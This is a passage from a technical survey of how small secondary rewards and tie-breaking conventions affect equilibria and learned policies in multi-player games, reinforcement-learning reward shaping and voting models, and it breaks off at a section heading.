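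In all of these equilibria, Player 2 loses an average of 2 chips per 96 hands. Player 1 always opens by checking (declining to bet), and Player 2 may then bluff by betting with one of the two lowest cards. If Player 2 never bluffs, Player 1 loses 2 chips per 96 hands and Player 3 wins 4. If it bluffs a quarter of the time, the most these equilibria allow, Player 1 loses 3 and Player 3 wins 5. Player 2 can therefore move an average of one chip per 96 hands from Player 1 to Player 3 without changing its own result, although nobody designed the game to allow this.

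This too depends on everyone playing the same equilibrium. Szafron and colleagues combine policies from different members of the family and find a case in which Player 2 loses 3 chips per 96 hands and Player 1 only 2, so Player 2's bluffing hurts Player 2 itself. Player 2 can avoid this by bluffing equally often with both weak cards. That guarantees its usual result if the others play policies from the family, but not against arbitrary opponents.

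The player who can transfer profit between the other two may vary with the details of the game. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), which analyzes a related version of the game, reports some equilibria in which Player 2 can do this and one in which Player 1 can.

### Friendly and antagonistic players

A player's way of breaking ties can affect everybody's rewards, including its own. In *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games*, Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) study whether a player benefits from breaking ties in its opponent's favour. In their game, Alice and Bob take turns removing pebbles from a heap, and the number removed must belong to a fixed set. Each keeps the pebbles they take and wants as many as possible. The game ends when the heap is too small for another move, so some pebbles may be left over and the rewards need not sum to a constant.

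A friendly player breaks ties by choosing the move that leaves the opponent with the most, and an antagonistic player by choosing the move that leaves the opponent with the least. Both put their own total first, so these tie-breaking preferences are lexicographic secondary rewards. Each player's convention is fixed and known before the game, applies at every heap size, and cannot depend on what the opponent has done.

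Suppose the allowed numbers are 3 and 5 and the heap has 14 pebbles. Alice can get 8 whether she starts with 3 or 5. If both players are friendly, she takes 3, Bob takes 3, Alice takes 5 and Bob takes the last 3, which gives Bob 6. If both are antagonistic, Alice takes 5, Bob takes 5 and Alice takes 3, which leaves Bob with 5 and one pebble left over.

Bhagat and colleagues prove that, with two allowed numbers, neither player is ever worse off when both are friendly than when both are antagonistic. This follows from a stronger result. If one of two friendly players turns antagonistic, that player's total stays exactly the same, while the other's stays the same or falls. If the larger number is at least twice the smaller, the conventions don't affect either player's total.

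In the three-player tree, by contrast, Player 2 gained a point by being hostile, because hostility at (c) drives Player 1 to (b), which is better for Player 2. If (b) had instead offered a single outcome worth 3 to Player 1 and only 2 to Player 2, Player 2 would have wanted a reputation for friendliness. So would the chooser in the toy game with a partner, since it earns nothing unless the partner trusts it enough to join. Which reputation is better depends on whether the tied player gains or loses when others avoid its decision. Either can happen in a tree with freely chosen rewards, but in subtraction games with two numbers, the rewards are so constrained that the tied player's total is the same either way.

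With more than two numbers, both effects appear. Let the set be {4, 5, 9} and the heap 61, with Alice friendly and moving first:

| Alice takes | Alice's total if Bob is friendly | Alice's total if Bob is antagonistic | Bob's total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| 5 | 33 | 32 | 28 |
| 9 | 33 | 32 | 28 |

If Bob is friendly, Alice takes 5 or 9 and Bob gets 28. If he is antagonistic, those moves lose their advantage and Alice faces a three-way tie. Because she is friendly, she breaks the tie in Bob's favour by taking 4, and he gets 29. Bob gains from being antagonistic only because Alice isn't antagonistic too. If both are, he gets 27.

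With the set {3, 8, 11, 13} and a heap of 36, Bob ends up with fewer pebbles if he is antagonistic. If both players are friendly, Alice can get 22 by taking 8 or 11, and she takes 8 because it gives Bob 14 instead of 13. If Bob is antagonistic, taking 8 would get her only 21, so she takes 11 and Bob gets 13.

Bhagat and colleagues conjecture that two friendly players never do worse than two antagonistic ones, for any subtraction set. They tested 200 random sets of each size from three to ten numbers, with heaps of up to 300, and found no exception. This is decent evidence about subtraction games but weak evidence about other games. In the three-player tree, for example, changing Player 2 from friendly to hostile towards Player 1 raises its reward from 4 to 5, and no other player has a tie to break.

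A tie-breaking rule that responds to earlier moves can do better than either fixed convention. In a game of Megiddo's, Player 1 first decides whether Player 2 gets 1 or 0, and Player 2 then decides whether Player 1 gets 1 or 0. Neither can affect its own reward directly, and all four combinations can occur in subgame-perfect equilibria. If Player 2 is known to give 1 whatever happens, Player 1 has no reason to give 1. But Player 2 can instead copy Player 1's choice (tit-for-tat) without lowering its own reward. If Player 1 knows this, it is no longer indifferent, because it earns 1 by giving 1 and 0 otherwise, so both get 1.

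### Kingmaking

Board-game players have long known a version of this problem called kingmaking, which Duncan's *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions* defines as a situation in which a player with no hope of winning can determine who wins. When only winning counts, all of that player's moves are tied at 0. Moves in a lost position in a two-player game are also tied at 0, but the opponent wins regardless. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that kingmaking can also arise in wargames with more than two sides, where negotiation may become vital.

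Duncan's example comes from Yavalath, in which players place pieces on a hexagonal board and try to make a line of four. It is Black's turn, and Black cannot win. Red is about to complete a line. If Black blocks it, White wins, and if Black plays anywhere else, Red wins.

Assuming that players are selfish doesn't determine how a player ranks wins by the others. In *Player preferences in N-player games*, Edixhoven and Kosters (2018) tried to simplify three-player game trees by assuming that players take a certain win when they can and prefer a possible win to a certain loss. They then added a more cautious form of selfishness, which ranks many more positions. Under both assumptions, a win for Player 2 and a win for Player 3 remain incomparable for Player 1.

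Game designers have therefore tried to restrict the kingmaker by rule. The Stop-Next rule, which dates from 2002, forbids a player from letting the next player win on the next turn if there is an alternative. In the Yavalath position, Black must therefore block Red, so White wins. The rule makes the result predictable, but other players can exploit it. Duncan describes a position in Chromatix, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, in which Pink plays so that Grey's forced block against Maroon completes Pink's own connection. The rule also applies only to wins on the next turn. A player may still set up the next player for a later win, or give the third player an immediate one.

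An older proposal leaves the kingmaker free to choose but gives them a motive. John McCarthy suggested around 1950, while playing games with John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, that a player who cannot win should hurt whoever has hurt them most. Like tit-for-tat, this gives the others a reason to behave well earlier. Duncan doubts that it works as a formal rule, because players may disagree about who did the most harm and whether the revenge was adequate. Duncan recommends it as etiquette instead.

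Both proposals assume that the kingmaker is indifferent. If second place is worth more than third, the kingmaker may have a preference, and Stop-Next can then force it to act against its own interest. In one endgame of Alaric, a territory-capturing game, White can take second place by letting Red win. Stop-Next makes White block Red, after which Black captures everything and White ties with Red on zero. Duncan and two other designers drafted an exception for such cases, but they limited it to two moves ahead because under a broader one players would argue over proofs about how the game would continue.

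Duncan also describes the reverse of kingmaking, "princemaking", in which a player who is certain to win decides who comes second. This is closer to the toy game with a partner, where the chooser wins either way. In one position from Feedback Morro, a game about forming long lines of stones, White is already certain to win. A white stone in the top right corner would give Black second place, and one in the upper left would give it to Red. The suggested remedy is to stop the winner from playing further and let the other two play on for second place.

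## When a secondary reward leaves the main objective intact

An agent that receives a weighted sum of two rewards may give up some of the main reward to earn more of the secondary one. For a single agent in a finite problem, a small enough weight on the secondary reward prevents this.

### How small the weight must be

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state. Let M(π) and S(π) be the expected main and secondary returns of a policy π, and suppose the agent maximises M(π) + w · S(π). Let Δ be the gap in main return between the best policy and the best suboptimal deterministic policy, and let W be the difference between the highest and lowest possible secondary returns. If 0 < w < Δ/W, every policy that maximises the total also maximises the main return.

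To see why, compare an optimal policy π* with a deterministic policy π that is not optimal on the main reward. π* leads by at least Δ on the main reward and trails by at most W on the secondary one, so its total is higher by at least

Δ − wW > 0.

So no such π can have the highest total. A randomised policy's return on each reward is a weighted average of the returns of deterministic policies, with the same weights for both rewards. It can have the highest total only if every deterministic policy in that average does. Those policies are then all optimal on the main reward, so the randomised policy is too.

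All the optimal policies have the same main return, so the agent picks one with the highest secondary return. When the secondary reward's weight is below Δ/W, the weighted sum therefore gives the same result as a lexicographic order. In the toy game with a mistaken secondary reward of 10 for the losing move, Δ is 1 and W is 10, so the bound is 0.1. The true threshold was 1/9, because playing left also earns some secondary reward, which the bound leaves out.

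The bound on the weight is much tighter when the best plans have similar chances of winning. Suppose the best plan wins with probability 0.90, the next best wins with probability 0.89, and the secondary return lies between 0 and 1. The weight must then be below 0.01. If the weight is 0.05, and the worse plan earns the full bonus while the better plan earns none, the worse plan scores 0.94 and the better one 0.90. The agent therefore chooses the worse plan and wins one fewer game in a hundred on average. The chosen policy can trail on the main reward by no more than it gains from the bonus, which is at most wW, or five percentage points here.

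W can also be large. A bonus of up to 1 per move in a game of 200 moves gives a W of 200, which lowers the safe weight in the same example to 0.00005. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can also make an agent prefer longer episodes. The Go program KataGo, which rewards a better score as well as a win, keeps its score term within fixed limits.

On the other hand, the bound can be far too cautious. Suppose the choice between 0.90 and 0.89 comes up in only one game in a thousand. Δ is then 0.00001, and if tied moves elsewhere make W equal to 1, the bound requires a weight below 0.00001. But the agent would also collect the bonus for the worse move only once in a thousand games, so any weight below 0.01 is harmless in that position. Finding Δ exactly means more or less solving the game, so designers have to guess a weight and test it.

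A secondary reward can break an exact tie however small its weight. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several actions tie for best in a state, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make any one of them the only best action there. The proof adds a small ε to the chosen action's value, then works backwards to a reward function that would produce the new values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε at any step, where γ is the discount factor, and the worse actions stay worse. Xu is mainly concerned that this sensitivity causes unstable behaviour, but it also allows a small secondary reward to break ties.

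### Potential-based shaping

The weight bound depends on the game. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a type of extra reward that is safe at any size and in any game. The paper is about reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way so that the agent learns faster. These added rewards can lead the agent to learn badly wrong behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

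Their solution gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It gains the potential of a state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

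Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same discount, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and the cyclist would gain nothing overall by riding in circles.

The same calculation works from any later state s. *TACO* (2026) proves that the potential-based reward lowers the value of every action there by Φ(s), so tied actions stay tied. In the earlier game with a safe and a sharp first move, suppose the position after the safe move has a potential of 0.5 and every other position has 0. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.5 for playing safe and loses it on the next move, so both first moves are still worth exactly one win.

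Shaping of this kind therefore cannot break ties. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) proves that a bonus for diverse reasoning in a language model preserves the optimal policies if it takes the form of a potential that ends at zero. By the same proof, such a bonus cannot make a diverse policy better than an equally accurate repetitive one. A bonus without this form could, but the model might learn to exploit it.

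Shaping can still affect which of the tied policies an agent learns. Suppose a greedy Q-learner plays the safe-or-sharp game with all its estimates starting at 0. It breaks ties in favor of the safe move and, after the sharp move, in favor of the winning follow-up. Without shaping, it plays safe, wins and never tries the sharp move. If the position after the safe move has a potential of −0.5, the first safe move earns a shaping reward of −0.5, and its estimate drops below 0. The second move earns a shaping reward of +0.5, but at first this raises only the second move's estimate. In the next game the agent therefore plays sharp, wins and never goes back to the safe move.

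*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains the effect by showing that the shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one whose value estimates in each state start at that state's potential. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence requires the agent to choose actions by comparing their values within a state, and that it should not be assumed for neural networks. Shaping makes no difference to policy gradient learners with exact gradients. It lowers both an action's value and the policy's average value by Φ(s), so the action's advantage, and hence every update, stays the same, and the starting policy still determines how the tie is broken.

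Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any change without the potential form, apart from rescaling the original reward, may produce suboptimal policies in some problem. The weight bound is consistent with this result because it uses Δ and W, which are facts about one particular problem.

The potentials can change during training, provided that the potential added when the agent arrives at a state is the same one deducted when it leaves. Bahrpeyma points out that this condition can fail in programs that store past moves and recalculate their rewards later. Suppose the program recalculates the reward for arriving after the safe move with a new potential of 0.7 but leaves the stored deduction at the old 0.5. The safe move then gains an extra 0.2, which accidentally breaks the tie.

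A nonzero potential at the end of an episode also breaks ties. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential added when the agent enters a state is normally subtracted on its next move, but no move follows the final state. The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on the agent's actions because, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes, the agent can influence where it ends up. In the one-player toy game, suppose the final state after left has a potential of 0.1 and all other states have 0. Without discounting, left is worth 1.1 and centre 1. The potential acts as an ordinary secondary reward for the outcome and is safe only if it is small compared with Δ. With discounting, even a positive potential that is the same at every ending favours quick endings.

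Some designers deliberately accept this risk. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal and final potentials are zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points this out and uses a method that leaves the final potentials nonzero.

### Potentials with several agents

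In a game with several agents, each can have its own potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that this leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, again provided the potentials are zero at the end. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and shaping does not change its best policies. In an equilibrium, every agent plays such a best policy, so the equilibria stay the same too. Lu and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any extra reward without the potential form, there may be a game in which it creates an equilibrium that the original game lacks.

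In the toy game with a partner, "join, left" and "stay out, centre" therefore both remain equilibria under any such shaping. They also remain subgame-perfect, because the argument applies from every point in the game.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, independently proved that shaping preserves the equilibria. They also showed experimentally that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what each agent tries and therefore what all of them experience. A good potential may make the agents more likely to find a better equilibrium, but Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) stress in *Coordinating the Crowd* that this isn't guaranteed. They instead change the agents' incentives outright, for example with road tolls, and use simulations to find the changes that produce the best overall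 result.

### Newer ways to protect the objective

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, start with an arbitrary bonus and correct it only where it would change which actions are best. Their method, ADOPS, was designed for bonuses that encourage exploration. In its ideal form, which requires the true values of all actions, it lowers the bonus of a bad action until the action's total is slightly below the best. It raises the bonus of each good action until all good actions have the same total. In the toy game with the mistaken secondary reward, this gives:

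| Move | Main reward | Original bonus | Corrected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Centre | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | Just under 2 | Just under 2 |

The correction prevents the agent from losing on purpose, but it also removes the intended preference for left. Ideal ADOPS preserves the whole set of optimal policies, so it cannot select among them.

The practical version replaces the true values with a critic's estimates for the agent's current policy, and it can favour one optimal action over another. Suppose the agent always plays centre and its critic estimates the bonus return from centre as 0. Left keeps its bonus of 1, because the rule raises the bonuses of good actions but never lowers them, so the agent has a reason to switch to left. Once it has switched and the critic's estimates reflect the new policy, the rule raises centre's bonus to 1,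 and the agent has no reason to switch back. Forbes and colleagues prove that the practical version preserves the optimal set if training never ends at a policy they define as unstable, but their proof compares only actions with different main values, so it doesn't cover this case.

Tests of ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, showed that keeping a bonus from changing the main objective can make learning much harder. One earlier method subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode, and agents trained with it never scored. To cancel discounted bonuses, this method must divide the final deduction by the discount factor raised to the length of the episode. With a factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, this multiplies the deduction by about 23,000. Another method gradually reduces the bonus to zero, and its agents' scores fell sharply as the bonus disappeared.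 All versions of ADOPS did better than these methods, and a version that phased in the correction also beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin.

A bonus that fades to zero may still affect how the agent breaks ties between winning moves. Once the bonus is gone, the main reward gives the agent no reason to abandon whichever winning move it learned under the bonus.

Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, keep the rewards separate instead. Each agent has one policy trained on the true reward and others trained on assistance rewards. A controller trained only on the true reward chooses which policy acts at each step. In a small StarCraft battle, the true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, while the assistance reward counted damage to the enemy but not survival. Agents with a controller won nearly all their battles,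 while agents trained on damage alone or on the sum of both rewards won about half.

This method preserves all the optimal policies, because the controller is indifferent between two policies that win equally often. The damage reward can influence which one the controller ends up using, by determining what the agents practise, but it does not rank winning policies. The method would therefore be a poor choice for a designer who wanted the agents to win and, other things equal, to do more damage.

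*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the reward altogether. It learns a new reward for each agent that is meant to rank complete trajectories, or records of play, in the same order as the original reward. Trajectories that had equal returns should still have equal returns. Abboud and Gal conclude that a new reward with exactly the same ordering preserves every agent's best responses and therefore all Nash equilibria.

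The argument works only if no agent randomises, because the proof requires each choice to lead to a single trajectory once the other agents' policies are fixed. If an opponent randomises, a choice can lead to several trajectories, and the ranking of individual trajectories does not determine how the choices rank by average reward.

A version of matching pennies in which the first player can sit out shows that the equilibria can change even when each player's outcomes stay in the same order. The first player earns 3 if the coins match, 0 if they differ and 1 for sitting out. The second earns 3 if they differ, 0 if they match and 1 if the first player sits out. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the first player averages 1.5. Raising the first player's reward for sitting out from 1 to 2 preserves the order of outcomes, but 2 is more than 1.5, so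 the first player always sits out in every equilibrium of the new game, and the two games have no equilibrium in common.

Potential-based shaping does not have this problem. It changes the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount, so the averages also change by that amount. The theorem motivates Abboud and Gal's method more than it guarantees the result, because their program learns the ordering only approximately. In a gridworld with delayed rewards, their program still helped teams of 16 and 32 agents learn faster than a standard distance-based potential did.

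### What a small bonus can do in a game

Suppose each player in a finite game receives a bonus, weighted by w, on top of its main reward, and no player's expected bonus can vary by more than W. In any equilibrium of the game with bonuses, a player who deviates alone cannot raise its total reward, so any gain in main reward must be offset by at least as large a loss in weighted bonus, which is at most wW. The same policies are therefore an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which no player can gain more than wW by deviating alone.

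As w shrinks to zero, so does this possible gain. Expected rewards change continuously with the players' probabilities, so if the equilibria approach a limit, no player can gain by deviating from it, and the limit is an exact equilibrium of the original game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, this also limits how much an opponent can exploit either player. At the equilibrium with bonuses, a player's main reward is at most wW below the value of the game, since otherwise the player would switch to a policy that guarantees the value. The opponent can lower that reward by at most another wW by deviating. Each player's policy therefore guarantees at least the value of the game minus 2wW.

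Unlike in the single-agent case, there may be no positive weight on the secondary reward at which the equilibrium is also an exact equilibrium of the original game. In ordinary matching pennies, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If the player who wants the coins to match also gets a bonus of 0.1 for choosing heads, only the opponent's policy changes at equilibrium. The player with the bonus still chooses heads half the time, because otherwise the opponent could do better by always choosing one side. The opponent now chooses heads 45% of the time instead of 50%, which makes heads and tails equally good for the player with the bonus.

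A bonus also has no effect on a choice that never comes up. In the toy game with a partner, a tiny bonus for playing left makes "join, left" the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. But "stay out, centre" is still a Nash equilibrium, because the chooser never moves and so cannot collect the bonus. The partner benefits from the bonus only if it sometimes joins during training or reasons about what the chooser would do.

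A strict equilibrium survives any small enough bonus. In a finite game, a player who switches alone to another deterministic policy loses at least some positive amount δ. A bonus can make up for at most wW of this loss, so if w is below δ/W, every such switch still makes the player worse off. In the example of the couple choosing between the opera and the football, the football fan earns 1 when both go to the opera and would earn 0 by going to the football alone. If going to the football earns a bonus of w, both outcomes where the couple goes out together remain strict equilibria as long as w is below 1.

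Small rewards can therefore break ties, but they cannot eliminate a strict equilibrium. Which of several strict equilibria the players reach depends on other factors, such as their starting policies or noise in learning. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is roughly the safer one when players are unsure what the others will do, even if another equilibrium would give everyone a higher reward. The stag hunt, a game about whether to trust a partner, is the usual test case. To rule out the worse equilibrium, a designer needs a reward large enough to outweigh what a player would lose by being the only one to leave it, and a reward of that size changes the game.

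### Lexicographic learning and tolerances

A lexicographic learner avoids choosing a weight. Gábor and colleagues proposed this approach in 1998, and *EvoIdeator* (2026) builds on it.

A lexicographic order is easy to get wrong when written as a single formula. *EvoIdeator* trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores them on five primary and four secondary yes-or-no items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items it meets. As written, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7, while an idea that meets all five primary items earns 5. The formula also ignores the secondary items once an idea meets four primary ones, whereas a lexicographic order would use them to break ties between ideas with equal primary scores.

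A true lexicographic learner still has inexact estimates. Suppose two moves both win 90% of the time, and the agent has tried each in 1,000 games. The chance that they have won exactly the same number of games is about 3%. The other 97% of the time, an agent that requires exact equality picks whichever move happened to win more and ignores the secondary reward. With a neural network's estimates, exact equality is even rarer.

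The agent therefore needs a tolerance. If it treated values within two percentage points as equal, it would recognise the tie about 87% of the time. But if the second move really won only 89% of the time, it would call the two moves tied about 77% of the time. With more data, say 100,000 games with each move, a tolerance of half a point would give the right answer in both cases more than 99.9% of the time. But to choose that tolerance, the designer has to know that the gap to look for is about one point, so a lexicographic order does not remove the need to know Δ.

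If the tolerance lets an agent give up one percentage point at every move, the losses can add up over a long game. Skalse and colleagues also give a definition that applies to whole policies. It keeps the policies whose main return is within a tolerance of the best, and then narrows these to the ones whose secondary return is within a second tolerance of the best among them. The total loss on the main reward can then never exceed the first tolerance, however long the game. An agent that follows this definition exactly can still give up some main reward to earn more of the secondary one.

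Sometimes the designer wants the agent to give up some performance on the main objective to do better on the secondary one. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) makes task performance the main objective and robustness the secondary one, with a tolerance that sets how much performance the agent may give up for robustness.

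## Small secondary motives in economic models

Economists often add a weak second motive to a model when the players' main payoffs leave them indifferent. Players in these models usually know every payoff exactly, so even an arbitrarily weak second motive breaks ties.

### Honest and lazy voters

Suppose five voters choose between candidates A and B by plurality, where each casts one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. All five prefer A. If all five nevertheless vote for B, no single voter can change the winner, because one switch only changes the result from 5–0 to 4–1. All five voting for B is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

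*Plurality Voting with Truth-Biased Agents* (Obraztsova, Markakis and Thompson, 2013) studies voters who get a tiny extra payoff ε for voting truthfully. As with the gap bound in the previous section, ε is smaller than any difference in how much a voter values two candidates, so a voter who can improve the result by lying still does. In the example, each voter now gains ε by switching from B to A, and the bad equilibrium disappears. With two candidates, truthful voting is always the only equilibrium.

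With three candidates, some voters may still lie. In an example from Obraztsova and colleagues, two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. Ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. If everyone votes truthfully, A wins the three-way tie, although four of the six voters like A least. If one of C's supporters votes for B instead, B wins with three votes. This is an equilibrium, because A would win again if that voter went back to C. It is not an equilibrium for both of C's supporters to vote for B, because either could go back to C and collect ε without changing the result.

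But one of B's supporters could equally well vote for C, and then C would win in equilibrium. As in the opera-or-football problem, the preference for truth does not determine whether B or C wins, because in each case the lying voter would lose much more than ε by being honest.

The same preference can leave an election with no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Take five voters, with ties again going to the earlier letter:

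| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 and 3 | B | A or C | A or C |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 5 | C | B | A |

If everyone is truthful, B and C get two votes each and B wins. Voter 4 can do better by voting for A, who then ties with B and wins. Voter 5 prefers B to A and responds by voting for B, who wins with three votes. Voter 4's lie now achieves nothing, so voter 4 returns to C to collect ε. Voter 5's lie is then unnecessary, so voter 5 also returns to C, and the cycle can start again. No other combination of votes is stable either. Without ε, this election has several pure equilibria, such as everybody voting for A.

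*Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (Thompson, Lev and colleagues, 2013) simulated 1,000 elections with ten voters, five candidates and random preferences. Without the preference for truth, each election had over a million pure equilibria. With ε equal to a millionth, the median election had three, no election had more than 30, and 1.1% had no equilibrium. Elections with an odd number of voters lacked an equilibrium much more often. The candidate who would have won under truthful voting won in 42% of the equilibria with ε, compared with 22% without it. But all the equilibria produced the same outcome in only 4.4% of the elections, so the tiny motive usually left more than one possible winner.

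Large elections are more likely to have an equilibrium. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) note in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that truthful voting is an equilibrium whenever the winner leads by at least two votes. They expect such a lead in most elections with many voters and few candidates.

*Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2010) gives voters a different small motive, which is to avoid the slight effort of voting. These "lazy" voters abstain unless their vote improves the result. Ties are settled at random, and every voter considers an election with no votes the worst outcome. If all five voters prefer A, one votes for A and the other four abstain. This motive also rules out the equilibrium in which all five vote for B.

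If one of the five prefers B, however, no pure equilibrium remains. When a single A supporter votes, the B supporter also votes and forces a tie. A second A supporter then votes to break the tie. The B supporter can no longer affect the result and stays home, so one of the two A supporters no longer needs to vote. Desmedt and Elkind prove that a candidate can win outright in a pure equilibrium only if every voter ranks that candidate first. A tie requires the tied candidates to have equal support. Truth-biased voters would instead elect A by four votes to one.

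*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) criticizes both motives, because truth bias sometimes leaves no equilibrium, and lazy voters typically all abstain but one in equilibrium. The second problem seems worse for predicting real elections, where many people vote.

### Partial honesty

A mechanism designer can change the ballot. Suppose the designer wants to choose an outcome that depends on people's preferences, and the people all know one another's preferences but the designer doesn't. A social choice rule lists the desirable outcomes for each possible set of preferences. A mechanism implements the rule if its Nash equilibria always produce exactly those outcomes.

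Eric Maskin showed that, with ordinary self-interested players, this is possible only for monotonic rules. A rule is monotonic if an outcome stops being desirable only when somebody comes to prefer another outcome to it.

Choosing the plurality winner violates this condition. Suppose two members of a committee of five rank a first, and the other three rank b, c and d first, so a wins. If the supporters of c and d, who both ranked b second, then move b up to first, b should win by three to two. But nobody has changed how they rank a against any other option. If a was an equilibrium outcome of some mechanism before, it still is, because nobody has gained a reason to deviate.

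In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Dutta and Sen (2011) assume that at least one person is partially honest. Such a person tells the truth whenever doing so gives them an outcome at least as good as lying would, so honesty comes second in a lexicographic order. They prove that, under this assumption and with three or more people, every rule that satisfies "no veto power" can be implemented. No veto power requires a rule to count an outcome as desirable if everyone, or everyone but one, ranks it first. Most familiar voting rules, including plurality, meet this condition.

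The proof uses a mechanism in which each of the n people reports everybody's preferences, names an outcome and writes down a whole number. If at least n − 1 of them report the same preferences and outcome, and that outcome is desirable under those preferences, the planner chooses it. Otherwise, the person with the highest number gets the outcome they named.

In the committee, all five members could report the old preferences and name outcome a. Four matching reports are enough to determine the outcome, so nobody can change it alone, and purely self-interested members would have no reason to stop lying. But a partially honest member would rather report the new preferences, since the outcome is a either way, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. If the members disagree, at least n − 1 of them can get their favourite outcome by writing a high enough number. Disagreement can therefore be an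 equilibrium only if those n − 1 members already have their favourite, and the no-veto-power condition then makes that outcome desirable.

The planner does not need to know who the honest person is. Dutta and Sen also prove a version in which one particular person is honest with some probability, which can be arbitrarily small.

With two people, honesty helps much less. If their reports conflict, the planner can't tell who is lying and needs an outcome that gives neither a reason to lie. Even if both are partially honest, no mechanism can implement a rule that always counts each person's favourite as desirable.

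The mechanism is also peculiar because, when people disagree about the outcome, each wants to write a higher number than the others, and there is no highest number. Thompson and colleagues note that Dutta and Sen acknowledge how artificial it is. The theorem shows what a tiny preference for honesty makes possible in principle, but a group of learning agents might never converge under these rules.

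### A preference for simple strategies

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 4 and the other 0. Suppose they play forever and care about their average payoff. Each can guarantee an average of 1 by always defecting. By the folk theorem, any pair of averages the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome if it gives both players at least 1. On a graph, these pairs fill a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (3⅔, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3⅔).

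Rubinstein (1986) added a preference for simplicity to the repeated game in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Players want the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn it, prefer the one with the fewest states.

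This undermines the usual way to sustain cooperation, which is to cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect forever. That strategy takes two states, but if both players use it, neither ever reaches the second. Each would rather use a one-state machine that always cooperates, which the opponent could then exploit.

Cooperation can survive if the players use the punishing state at the start. For example, a machine can begin by defecting and switch to cooperation once its opponent has defected too. If the opponent later defects, the machine returns to its starting state. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 3. Against this machine, always defecting earns 1 and 4 alternately, an average of 2.5, and always cooperating earns 0. The second state is therefore worth keeping, since a player with only one state would earn less.

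Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) show in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that the equilibrium payoffs must lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix. Hernández and Solan (2014) explain in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that, with the payoffs above, the quadrilateral shrinks to two line segments, one from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1).

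The players can no longer sustain a pattern in which Player 1 alternates between cooperating and defecting while Player 2 always cooperates, which gives them average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. To stop Player 1 from defecting more often, Player 2 needs two cooperating states, one for each kind of round. Player 2 can save a state by merging them and using Player 1's moves to tell which round it is. This doesn't change the payoffs, so Player 2 prefers the smaller machine. But the smaller machine doesn't punish defection in any round, so Player 1 can defect all the time. In an equilibrium, each move by one player must therefore always go with the same move by the other, which leaves only the two diagonals.

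Rubinstein's original model is stricter still, because a player's machine has to remain the best choice at every stage of the game. Once both players are cooperating, neither needs the opening state again, so each would drop it and lose the ability to punish. Rubinstein proves that cooperation cannot be the outcome under this requirement.

### Leaders and followers

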